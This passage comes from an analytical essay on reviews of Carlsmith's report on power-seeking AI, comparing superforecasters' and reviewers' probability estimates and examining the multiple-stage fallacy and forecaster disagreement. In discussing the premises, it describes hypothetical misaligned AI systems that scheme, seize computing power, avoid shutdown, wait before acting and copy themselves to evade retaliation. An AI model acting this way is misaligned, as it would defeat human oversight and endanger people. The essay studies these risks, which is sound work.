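The refusal suggests that GPT-4o can recognise a terrible plan, which the tomato agent could not do. But it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do, because the scheming system that worries Carlsmith would give the same answer.

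Thorstad also criticises arguments that count possible goals and conclude that most of them favour seeking power. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. He values helping her and hates the other outcomes. If someone shuffled those values at random, he would probably become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would make that more likely. But his upbringing did not shuffle his values at random, so a longer list of possible crimes does not make him more dangerous.

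A second example concerns Turner's result about keeping options open, which seems to imply that most systems would avoid being shut down. Developers could give a system access to "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most systems will go in. If they do, the danger is easy to remove. But a clever system might notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and not care how many there are. In that case, counting options is a poor way to predict its behaviour outside Dreamland as well.

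Thorstad's point about degrees supports his 0.5% estimate for disempowerment better than his 0.1% estimate for alignment difficulty. Carlsmith counts a system as misaligned in the relevant sense if it would seek power in unintended ways on any input it meets in use, so a system that quietly took some extra computing power would qualify. Only the later premises require something closer to world conquest. If Thorstad's estimate for alignment difficulty had been ten times higher and his estimate for disempowerment ten times lower, his final answer would have been the same, but disempowerment would have accounted for 53% of the spread and alignment difficulty for 31%.

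### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The contract was for a review of Carlsmith's report and for separate forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after the exchange collapsed.

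According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, 21 superforecasters completed almost the same survey as the earlier reviewers. The main addition was a question about whether multiplying the probabilities of six premises had led them to a different estimate from the one they would have given directly. Good Judgment listed ten of the 21 as AI experts.

The superforecasters first answered on their own, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work as a team and challenge one another, and other superforecasters could add their judgements. A final round of updates followed in May 2023. The final medians use the latest forecast from everyone who took part, so they come from a larger group than the first-round medians. A difference between the two rounds therefore doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind.

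| Premise | First-round median | Final median | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's figure divided by the final median | Orders of magnitude | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 0.81 | −0.09 | −6% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | −0.05 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% | 0.69 | −0.16 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% | 2.6 | 0.41 | 30% |
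| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% | 8.0 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 0.38 | 27% |
| All six multiplied | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 25 | 1.39 | 100% |

The superforecasters' final median for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of their six medians.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians give a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. These premises narrow the gap between the two overall estimates, so their numbers in the table are negative. The last three premises widen the gap by much more. Carlsmith gave them a 25% chance of all being true if the first three were, while the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5%, which is about 49 times lower. Dividing 49 by 2 gives the 25-fold gap between the products of all six probabilities.

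Disempowerment alone accounts for nearly two thirds of that gap. The typical superforecaster expected developers to have serious trouble with alignment but expected humanity to stay in charge anyway. Garfinkel's scepticism, by contrast, was mainly about alignment difficulty.

The superforecasters disagreed with one another nearly as much as Carlsmith's reviewers had. In the first round, their answers on disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%. The share-of-spread calculation can include only 19 of them, because one left a premise blank and another answered 0%, which has no logarithm. High-impact failures account for 45% of the spread, disempowerment for 33%, catastrophe for 21% and alignment difficulty for only 3%.

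As with Thorstad, one extreme answer decides which premise ranks first. One forecaster gave high-impact failures a probability of 0.001%, and without that person disempowerment leads with 39%. Disempowerment is the strongest candidate for the premise that divided people most, because it is the only one that ranks first or second in both groups whether or not the most extreme reviewer is included.

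### From a trillion-dollar failure to a takeover

The superforecasters put the probability of human disempowerment at 5%, even assuming that misaligned AI systems had already caused more than $1 trillion of damage.

One point in their favour is that societies have survived much larger losses. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and Americans did not lose control of their country to the virus. But a virus does not try to prevent people from recovering, which is why Carlsmith thought things would look dire after a trillion-dollar failure of this kind.

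The superforecasters' low figure also depends on the deadline. In one of the separate forecasts, which assumed AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it loses control of AGI. Dividing their 1% for the main argument by their 80% for timelines gives only about 1.3% by 2070 if APS systems become possible. The questions are not identical, and the superforecasters evidently had a more demanding technology in mind for AGI, since they gave it a 40% chance by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. Still, the comparison suggests that some of them thought a takeover could happen, but after Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

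*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study, gives another clue to what sceptics have in mind. It describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran after superforecasters and specialists disagreed about AI in a tournament. The cruxes for people worried about AI concerned alignment, while the sceptics' cruxes were whether AI systems would have lethal technologies and whether anyone had shown them seeking power. This fits the pattern in the superforecasters' medians, since someone can accept that alignment is hard and still want to know how a misaligned system would defeat humanity.

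Carlsmith's report contains much of the material for such an objection. A system can be better than humans at some tasks without being able to do everything that physics allows. To get more computing power, it may have to buy, steal or manufacture it, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Developing new weapons can require laboratories and workers, which are hard to hide. Whether a system can break into other computers depends on the defences of the time, which may also use AI. Levinstein wanted the report to give more weight to AI systems that stay on the human side, and to human advantages that don't come from intelligence.

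People could also learn from earlier failures. Carlsmith mentions product recalls, new laws and international bans as possible responses, and there are precedents. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and governments have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Anonymous 2 added that the first warnings might come from people misusing AI. If criminals or armies cause harm with AI before any system acts on its own, the defences against them might also work against a misaligned system.

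Carlsmith gave 40% because all of this could fail. If abilities grow very quickly, people will have little time to respond. Safe methods may cost more or work less well than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system might behave well for years after people start using it, then act once other systems have thrown society into disorder. Threats of retaliation may not deter a system that has copied itself to many places, because there is no obvious target.

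Carlsmith wrote in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Someone who rejects this assumption has a reason to lower the probabilities of two premises. If a takeover is difficult, a system that tries is likely to fail, and expecting to fail gives it less reason to try. That judgement may explain both the superforecasters' 25% for high-impact failures and their 5% for disempowerment. These two premises account for 95% of the gap between the superforecasters' product and Carlsmith's.

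The superforecasters' numbers don't show that takeover is difficult. Their track records are good evidence of skill with questions that resolve within a few years, but no one has a track record of predicting whether humanity can recover from a trillion-dollar AI failure.

### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

The last premise is that a future in which AI systems have taken power from humanity would be much worse than the one humanity lost. If such a takeover happened, people could check their forecasts of it against what happened, but that would not settle whether the resulting future was much worse. Carlsmith has called this premise substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, which is one of the reasons he moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers.

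He gave 95% himself, but admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. He did not think intelligence by itself would give AI systems good values. A program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. His argument also did not assume that humans have a right to stay in charge forever. He thought AI systems might deserve moral concern, and that sharing power with them might even be right, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly.

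Thorstad lists other grounds for rejecting the premise. Some philosophers hold that the world is no better for containing happy people who would otherwise never have existed, so they would not count the absence of future people as much of a loss. Others think our descendants might suffer, or that wiser and more numerous successors might replace us. Thorstad, whose final estimate was the lowest of any reviewer's, still gave the premise 98%. Thorstad and Carlsmith therefore agreed that a permanent loss of human power would almost certainly be a catastrophe, and disagreed only about whether it would happen.

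Reviewers' answers to this premise depend both on their ethics and on what sort of systems they imagine taking over. Aschenbrenner gave 50% partly because he predicted that any systems able to take over would have goals close to human ones. In the first round, the median among the ten superforecasters listed as AI experts was 20%, compared with 95% among the other eleven. Knowing more about AI doesn't obviously help someone judge what makes a future valuable, so the experts may instead have pictured more benign systems or understood the question differently, perhaps taking an existential catastrophe to mean extinction. With groups this small, chance could also explain part of the difference.

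Without the ethical premise, the remaining premises give the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. This is 5.4% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on the superforecasters' medians, so the empirical disagreement is about tenfold. The ethical premise widens the gap by a further factor of 2.4. Readers can trust the superforecasters' record without adopting their ethics. Combining the superforecasters' first five medians with Carlsmith's last figure gives about 0.5% for the whole argument instead of 0.2%.

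## How much of the spread comes from the way the argument is divided and worded?

Multiplying six probabilities gives a small number unless nearly all of them are close to 100%. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought that this made estimates of AI risk too low. The division into premises seems to have lowered some estimates, by a factor of about 1.5 for Kokotajlo and perhaps 5 for Garfinkel, but these effects are too small to account for a range of two million to one. Reviewers can also read the same premise differently and so estimate the probability of different claims. This may have had a larger effect on a few of them. One reviewer's total might have been a thousand times higher if they had read the last premise as the others did.

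### The multiple-stage fallacy

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is the alleged error of underestimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages, each set too low. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, illustrated it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March, according to *multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. With a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, he would have had only a 25% chance. Whatever had helped Trump through the first four stages was likely to help with the last two, so his chances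 at each stage should have risen as he passed the earlier ones.

Soares accused Carlsmith of the same error in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. People who want to look reasonably uncertain stay near 50% on each step, so an argument with *n* steps tends to get a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's report has six-premise and three-premise versions of the argument, and his 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures. Soares worried that the method had produced most of the answer. The match is weak evidence for this, though, because only two of Carlsmith's six probabilities are below 50%, and he argued for each of them separately.

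Soares also tried the longer version himself. His three premises had given 77%, but his quick estimates for all six multiplied to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either. His remedy was to give later premises more extreme probabilities. If the first few steps of a list written decades earlier come true, whoever wrote it probably understood something important, and the remaining steps deserve more confidence.

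In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Kokotajlo gave the fallacy as a reason for answering 65% instead of 44%, the product of his six probabilities. A little caution in those probabilities would be enough to produce the gap. Their geometric mean is 87%, and raising it to 93% would bring the product to 65%.

### Carlsmith's case for dividing the argument

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do have many steps. Suppose someone predicts that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The right way to judge this is to multiply the probabilities of the steps, and the result should be tiny. An argument should be divided into the steps it actually has. If one underlying cause makes several premises likely, that cause should be its own premise. For Trump, a forecaster could have asked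 how likely he was to be a very effective campaigner, then how likely he was to win in either case.

For AI risk, Carlsmith suggested a few such causes: rapid growth in AI abilities, a generally incompetent response from society, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when APS systems arrive. He also thought that any version of the argument needs at least three claims: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He considered giving disempowerment a higher probability, because AI systems may be more likely to be able to take over in worlds where a trillion-dollar AI failure occurs. Raising it from 40% to 60% would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

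Soares also proposed multiplying the probabilities of the steps needed for survival. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The same modesty makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's argument, because that argument multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe.

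Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three. A mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, and people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. This is a strong reply to Soares's particular list, because multiplying the probabilities gives a fair estimate of survival only if every item is necessary. Carlsmith's last few premises meet that condition better, since it is hard to describe a takeover by AI systems in which humanity doesn't lose power.

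Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was a post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman argued that breaking an estimate into steps makes people think about each one and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also pointed out that two examples of failure don't show whether the method usually helps or hurts, which would take a larger collection of forecasts with known outcomes.

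### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland thought Carlsmith had asked the wrong question. He wanted reviewers to ask how humanity could reach a position where nobody will release an AI system that takes over. This is like looking for a "win condition" in a strategy board game, a position from which a player is very likely to win. He suggested two possible positions of this kind: an agreement among the major developers to slow down, or safe AI systems that police the dangerous ones.

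Reviewers' answers could depend on how many developers they picture. A reviewer who pictures one company may think it will probably be careful. But if ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%. Carlsmith's premises cover this case, since they are about whether *some* systems will seek power. Lifland complained that reviewers find it hard to keep the number of developers in mind, and that the very high probabilities it might justify feel overconfident.

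Carlsmith replied that a good future requires much more than avoiding an AI takeover, so a reviewer would also have to consider people misusing safe AI systems, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. He agreed, though, that the report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody releases a dangerous system. His objection doesn't apply to Lifland's narrower suggestion, because one can ask which situations are stable enough to prevent a takeover without asking which would be best.

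### Experiments on splitting events

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how the division of an event affects its judged probability. They asked people why a car might fail to start. One group saw a diagram with six kinds of cause, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a category for all other problems, to which they attributed 7.8% of failures. Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six causes missing. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to 46.8% in one group and 61.1% in the other, but it rose only to 14.0% and 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to what was missing. In another experiment, people judged a cause more important when it was shown as two separate branches.

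Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained results like these in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events by how much evidence, or support, comes to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Describing an event as a list of possibilities brings more evidence for it to mind, so people usually judge it more likely. In one study, Stanford students put the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%.

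These studies split an event into different ways it could happen, whereas Carlsmith split catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. Because catastrophe is avoided if any step fails, his list also describes six ways to survive. If support theory applies, describing survival in this detail should make it seem more likely to reviewers. The car study suggests that reviewers may also give too little weight to routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out, which would have the same effect. Both findings support Soares, though neither shows how large the effect was for Carlsmith's reviewers.

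An unaided guess can be wrong in the other direction. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on participants at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the invasion made the story easier to believe, and the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second.

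The blogger Bentham's Bulldog cites this fallacy to defend multi-stage estimates of AI risk. In a passage quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the blogger concedes that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but adds that people often fail to multiply when they should. A vivid account of an AI takeover could mislead a reviewer in the same way as the invasion of Poland example. So when a reviewer's direct estimate differs from the product of their stage estimates, the direct estimate isn't necessarily better.

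### Multiplied and direct estimates

The reviews offer only a limited test, because most reviewers seem to have calculated their total by multiplying their probabilities for each step. Of the nine people who gave Carlsmith six probabilities, only Kokotajlo gave a total that clearly differs from the product. Garfinkel was surprised that his probabilities multiplied to 0.4%. He was open to the idea that having so many steps had biased his answer downwards, even if the argument does need them, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

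Good Judgment had asked the superforecasters about this bias. In the first round, 17 of the 21 gave six probabilities and an overall figure that can be compared with their product. For 13 of the 17, the two match, allowing for rounding. The table shows the other four, along with Kokotajlo and Garfinkel.

| Person | Six answers multiplied | Direct estimate | Direct estimate divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
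| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | about 2%, expected before multiplying | 5 |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

Five of the six direct estimates are higher than the product, as Soares would predict, but the two largest gaps probably have another cause. AI expert 4 gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and an overall estimate of 5%. AI expert 9 gave them 40%, 15% and 10%, and an overall estimate of 15%. These answers make more sense if both experts estimated the chance that each event happens at all, rather than its chance given the earlier premises. Multiplying such figures counts the earlier doubts repeatedly, as in Karl's mistake about the dam. Another superforecaster, whose answers multiply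 to about 0.0002%, gave the overall probability as "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters' final medians look like better evidence for the fallacy, since they multiply to 0.2% while the median direct answer was 1%. But a product of medians can differ from the median of the products even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people judge an argument with two premises:

| Person | First premise | Second premise | Product |
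|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| *Median* | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, but the median product is 20%, the same fivefold gap. The difference went the other way in the first round, when the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9% but the median of their overall answers was 0.3%. The fivefold gap in the final round is therefore weak evidence of bias.

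Even where dividing the argument into premises lowered the estimates, it explains little of the spread. If it had lowered every estimate by the same factor, the ratios between them would not have changed. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's products differ by a factor of about 110 and their direct estimates by a factor of about 30, a gap a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale. The superforecasters' nonzero direct answers run from 0.000002% to 15%, almost exactly the same range as their products.

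Excessive caution should, if anything, have narrowed the spread, because reviewers who all stayed near 50% on every premise would all have ended up near 1.5%. Thorstad's estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment show almost none of that caution. But multiplication does magnify a reviewer's general tendency to give high or low probabilities. Someone who gives every premise 80% ends up at 26%, compared with 4.7% for someone who gives every premise 60%.

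### The same optimism in different places

Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner gave similar chances that high-impact failures and disempowerment would both happen, given the earlier premises (9% and 13%). Their estimates for the two separate steps were much further apart. Anonymous 1 gave high-impact failures 10% and disempowerment 90% if those failures occurred, while Aschenbrenner gave 65% and 20%. Both expected people to notice trouble and correct it, but Anonymous 1 expected this to happen before the damage reached $1 trillion, and Aschenbrenner expected much of it to happen afterwards.

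Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold therefore makes two similar views look like opposites. The threshold is still useful, because the two reviewers would react very differently to an actual trillion-dollar failure. Nanda wanted a separate premise about warning shots, which would have shown more directly how much each reviewer relied on them.

How the argument is divided also affects which premise appears to cause the most disagreement. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for 25% of the spread. If Carlsmith had combined high-impact failures and disempowerment into one premise, the combined premise would have accounted for 42%, well ahead of alignment difficulty, without any reviewer changing their mind.

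A definition can also move doubt from one premise to another. On the Open Philanthropy form, Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith preferred to measure a system's abilities against the world of 2021. By 2070, everyone else might have much better defences, so a system could meet Carlsmith's definition and still have little chance of gaining power. Garfinkel's definition would exclude such a system, so a reviewer who expects strong defences would give timelines a lower probability and disempowerment a higher one, and might end up with the same total.

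Soares caused a similar shift by answering about his own category of "scary" systems, which he thought were more dangerous than the systems in Carlsmith's category. He suspected that this had moved some of their disagreement from the premise about disaster to the premise about alignment.

### Different readings of the same premise

Anonymous 2 gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, while every other reviewer who answered it gave at least 50%. Anonymous 2 may have misread the premise. Their answers imply an overall probability below about 0.0005%, even if alignment difficulty is treated as certain. Replacing their answer on the last premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises that upper limit to just under 0.5%. Their answer on timelines also has two possible readings, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

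Other reviewers had trouble with *strategic awareness*, a system's understanding of what gaining power would do for it. Lifland wanted a clearer explanation of the term, and Thorstad asked how much a system would have to understand. One superforecaster answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of the term. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers because counting both was distorting the medians. This was a reasonable way to count each person once, but the average doesn't show how much the definition changed the forecaster's answers.

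Garfinkel's uncertainty about what counts as disempowerment went beyond borderline cases such as *The Age of Em*. He could easily recognise it if AI systems killed everyone or ran a government that imprisoned people, but he wasn't sure Carlsmith saw these as the typical cases. He found it hard to give a probability without knowing what the world would look like or how the AI systems would exercise power. Carlsmith replied that he mostly imagined outcomes like these, but would also include a future in which humans aren't persecuted but lack the resources to pursue their goals, especially beyond Earth. Someone who pictures extinction may think disempowerment much less likely, but more certain to be a catastrophe, than someone who pictures comfortable people with little say over the rest of the universe.

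Garfinkel was also unsure what counts as one AI system. Carlsmith's definition covers systems that can automate work such as engineering, which usually takes many people with different skills. Thousands helped to develop the International Space Station, for example. An AI system that did such work might be a single neural network or a large collection of programs, more like a company. Garfinkel was more optimistic about collections, because there might be no single part seeking power and people could stay involved at more points. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason for optimism but wanted his argument to cover both. A reviewer's probability for alignment difficulty could therefore depend on which kind they imagined, and the form had no question about this.

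## When does a spread of estimates carry information?

The spread in a set of estimates comes from differences in what reviewers know and from random error. A mistake they all make doesn't add to the spread, so Carlsmith's twelve reviewers could have agreed closely and all been wrong. Their disagreement also doesn't show that any of them knew something the others had missed. Finding that out takes other evidence, such as their reasons, repeated answers from the same people, or their records on other forecasts.

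### What makes up an estimate

A simple model splits each reviewer's estimate into four parts:

estimate = truth + shared error + effect of private information + noise

All four are on a logarithmic scale, so errors are measured in orders of magnitude. "Truth" here means the probability a careful person would give after seeing all the evidence anyone had at the time. A shared error moves every reviewer's estimate by the same amount. Private information is evidence or experience that only some reviewers have. Noise is variation unrelated to the truth, such as a misread question or a careless guess.

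Suppose the right probability for the dam disaster is 1%, and three engineers would answer 0.3%, 1% and 3% because of their different experience and some noise. If all three rely on an old map that makes floods look ten times rarer than they are, they will answer 0.03%, 0.1% and 0.3%. The highest answer is ten times the lowest in both cases, so nobody could discover the bad map by comparing the answers. The truth and the shared error cancel out of the ratio between any two estimates, leaving only the differences in private information and noise.

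Information and noise can produce the same spread of estimates. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, describe a game in which someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip should answer 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. A forecaster who hears about an unrelated coin, and mistakes it for the one in the game, will also answer 50% half the time and 0% half the time. The answers vary equally in both cases, but only the first forecaster's answers are related to the outcome. If every forecaster wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and knows nothing else, they will all answer 36%, which is wrong but produces no spread.

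Averaging estimates can also waste private information. Suppose two forecasters are estimating the probability that two coin flips both came up heads. If one knows that the first flip was a head and the other knows that the second was a tail, they will answer 50% and 0%. The average is 25%, but if they shared what they knew, both would answer 0%.

Over many rounds of the game, someone could tell these cases apart by checking the answers against the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues did this for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which had hundreds of questions on subjects such as the Syrian civil war and bond yields. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They estimated that removing all the noise would cut the error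 by about half. Removing bias, a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, would cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information.

They call separating noise from bias "difficult, arguably impossible" for a single event. Carlsmith's reviewers all judged a single event, with a deadline in 2070.

### How many opinions are twelve reviewers worth?

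Averaging several reviewers' estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out. It helps less when the errors are correlated. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 if knowing one reviewer's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all their errors are identical.

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers has errors with variance σ². The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

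For independent reviewers, it would be σ² ÷ n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twelve reviewers whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 provide about as much information as 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. Recruiting more people soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 in this case.

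| Correlation between errors | Effective number for 12 reviewers | Effective number for 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the correlation for Carlsmith's reviewers, but it is unlikely to be near zero, since they saw his probabilities first and had much the same public evidence about AI.

Reviewers can disagree widely even when their errors are correlated. The expected variance between reviewers is σ² × (1 − ρ), so a given spread could come from independent reviewers with modest errors or from correlated reviewers with much larger ones. For the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six probabilities, the geometric mean of their products is 4.7%, and a typical reviewer is about 0.75 orders of magnitude from that average, a factor of between five and six. If their errors are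 independent, the 4.7% is probably within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, or between about 2.5% and 9%. If the correlation is 0.5, the likely range is about 0.7% to 30%. The eight answers are the same in both cases, so they don't indicate which range to believe.

Averaging estimates can't remove an error they all share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages of forecasts beat individual forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise.

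### Disagreement and uncertainty in economics

How much forecasters disagree doesn't always match how uncertain each of them is, although economists have often used disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Three forecasters might all predict 3% inflation while admitting that it could be anything from 0% to 6%. They might instead predict 2%, 3% and 4%, each sure of being right.

Comparing disagreement with uncertainty requires a survey in which forecasters give both a single prediction and their probabilities for a range of outcomes. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1992), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, a reprint of their 1987 article, used a US survey of this kind covering 1969 to 1981. The standard deviation of inflation predictions across forecasters averaged 0.54 percentage points. The average forecaster's own probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so disagreement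 understated uncertainty by about a third.

Changes in disagreement were also only weakly linked to changes in uncertainty. Where Zarnowitz and Lambros found a clear relationship, an extra percentage point of disagreement usually went with only 0.1 to 0.2 points of extra uncertainty. They suggested that forecasters who feel very unsure have more reason to look at what others are predicting, because they don't want to be the only ones who are wrong. In that case, greater uncertainty could make predictions bunch together.

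Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explained the gap with a formula:

uncertainty = disagreement + expected variability of future shocks that affect everyone

A shock such as an oil crisis can make every inflation forecast wrong at once. Disagreement should therefore be a better guide to the likely error when there is little time for such shocks before the outcome is known. Carlsmith's reviewers were forecasting almost fifty years ahead, so their disagreement should be a weaker guide.

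Later tests with European data found little connection between disagreement and uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, followed individual forecasters in a European Central Bank survey from 1999 to 2017. Once they allowed for the date and for lasting differences between people, the distance between a forecaster's prediction and everyone else's explained almost none of that forecaster's uncertainty. Disagreement jumped during the 2008 financial crisis, but uncertainty depended much more on who was answering, as some people were consistently more confident than others. Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, also found disagreement to be "generally a poor proxy for uncertainty" in the same survey, although the strength of the link depended on how far ahead people were forecasting and how he measured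 disagreement. The best case for using disagreement as a proxy comes from a Bank of England survey that Rich and Tracy discuss, where it was useful when it changed a lot, as it did at the start of the crisis.

Carlsmith's high estimate was 400 times his low one, so his own uncertainty was larger than much of the disagreement among the reviewers. The eight reviewers' products differ by a factor of about 100, but adding Thorstad's answer raises that factor to two million. Because one more reviewer can change the spread so much, it is a poor measure of how unsure a careful person should be.

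Rich and Tracy also describe a model by Lahiri and Sheng that may help explain why reading the same report didn't bring the reviewers closer together. Forecasters in the model begin with different opinions and then see the same news. Their opinions converge if the news is clear, but if it is hard to interpret, they mostly keep the opinions they started with. The evidence on AI risk in the early 2020s was hard to interpret, so much of the reviewers' disagreement may have existed before they read Carlsmith's report.

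### Two committees for the same paper

Reviewers also disagree about questions less speculative than AI catastrophe. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. In 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organisers divided the reviewers into two groups at random, but split the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. In 2021 the organisers randomly split the people assigned to each duplicated paper, and didn't tell them about the experiment.

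Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results of both experiments in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

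The random figures are what would result if each committee accepted its actual share of papers but picked them by lottery. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two such committees would disagree on 2 × 22.7% × 77.3% = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but a second committee would still have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

Some of these disagreements were small. If close calls count as agreement, the committees disagreed on 16% of the papers in 2021 instead of 23%. But for 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions. Reviewers on either committee would have seen no disagreement among themselves, and could easily have concluded that the answer was obvious.

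The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. In a separate survey, coauthors disagreed roughly a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to measure a paper's merit objectively.

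If that is right, there is no true value for the reviewers to estimate, and some of the apparent noise in their scores is a difference in taste. By contrast, events could show whether most of Carlsmith's premises are true. The exception is the last premise, which depends partly on ethics.

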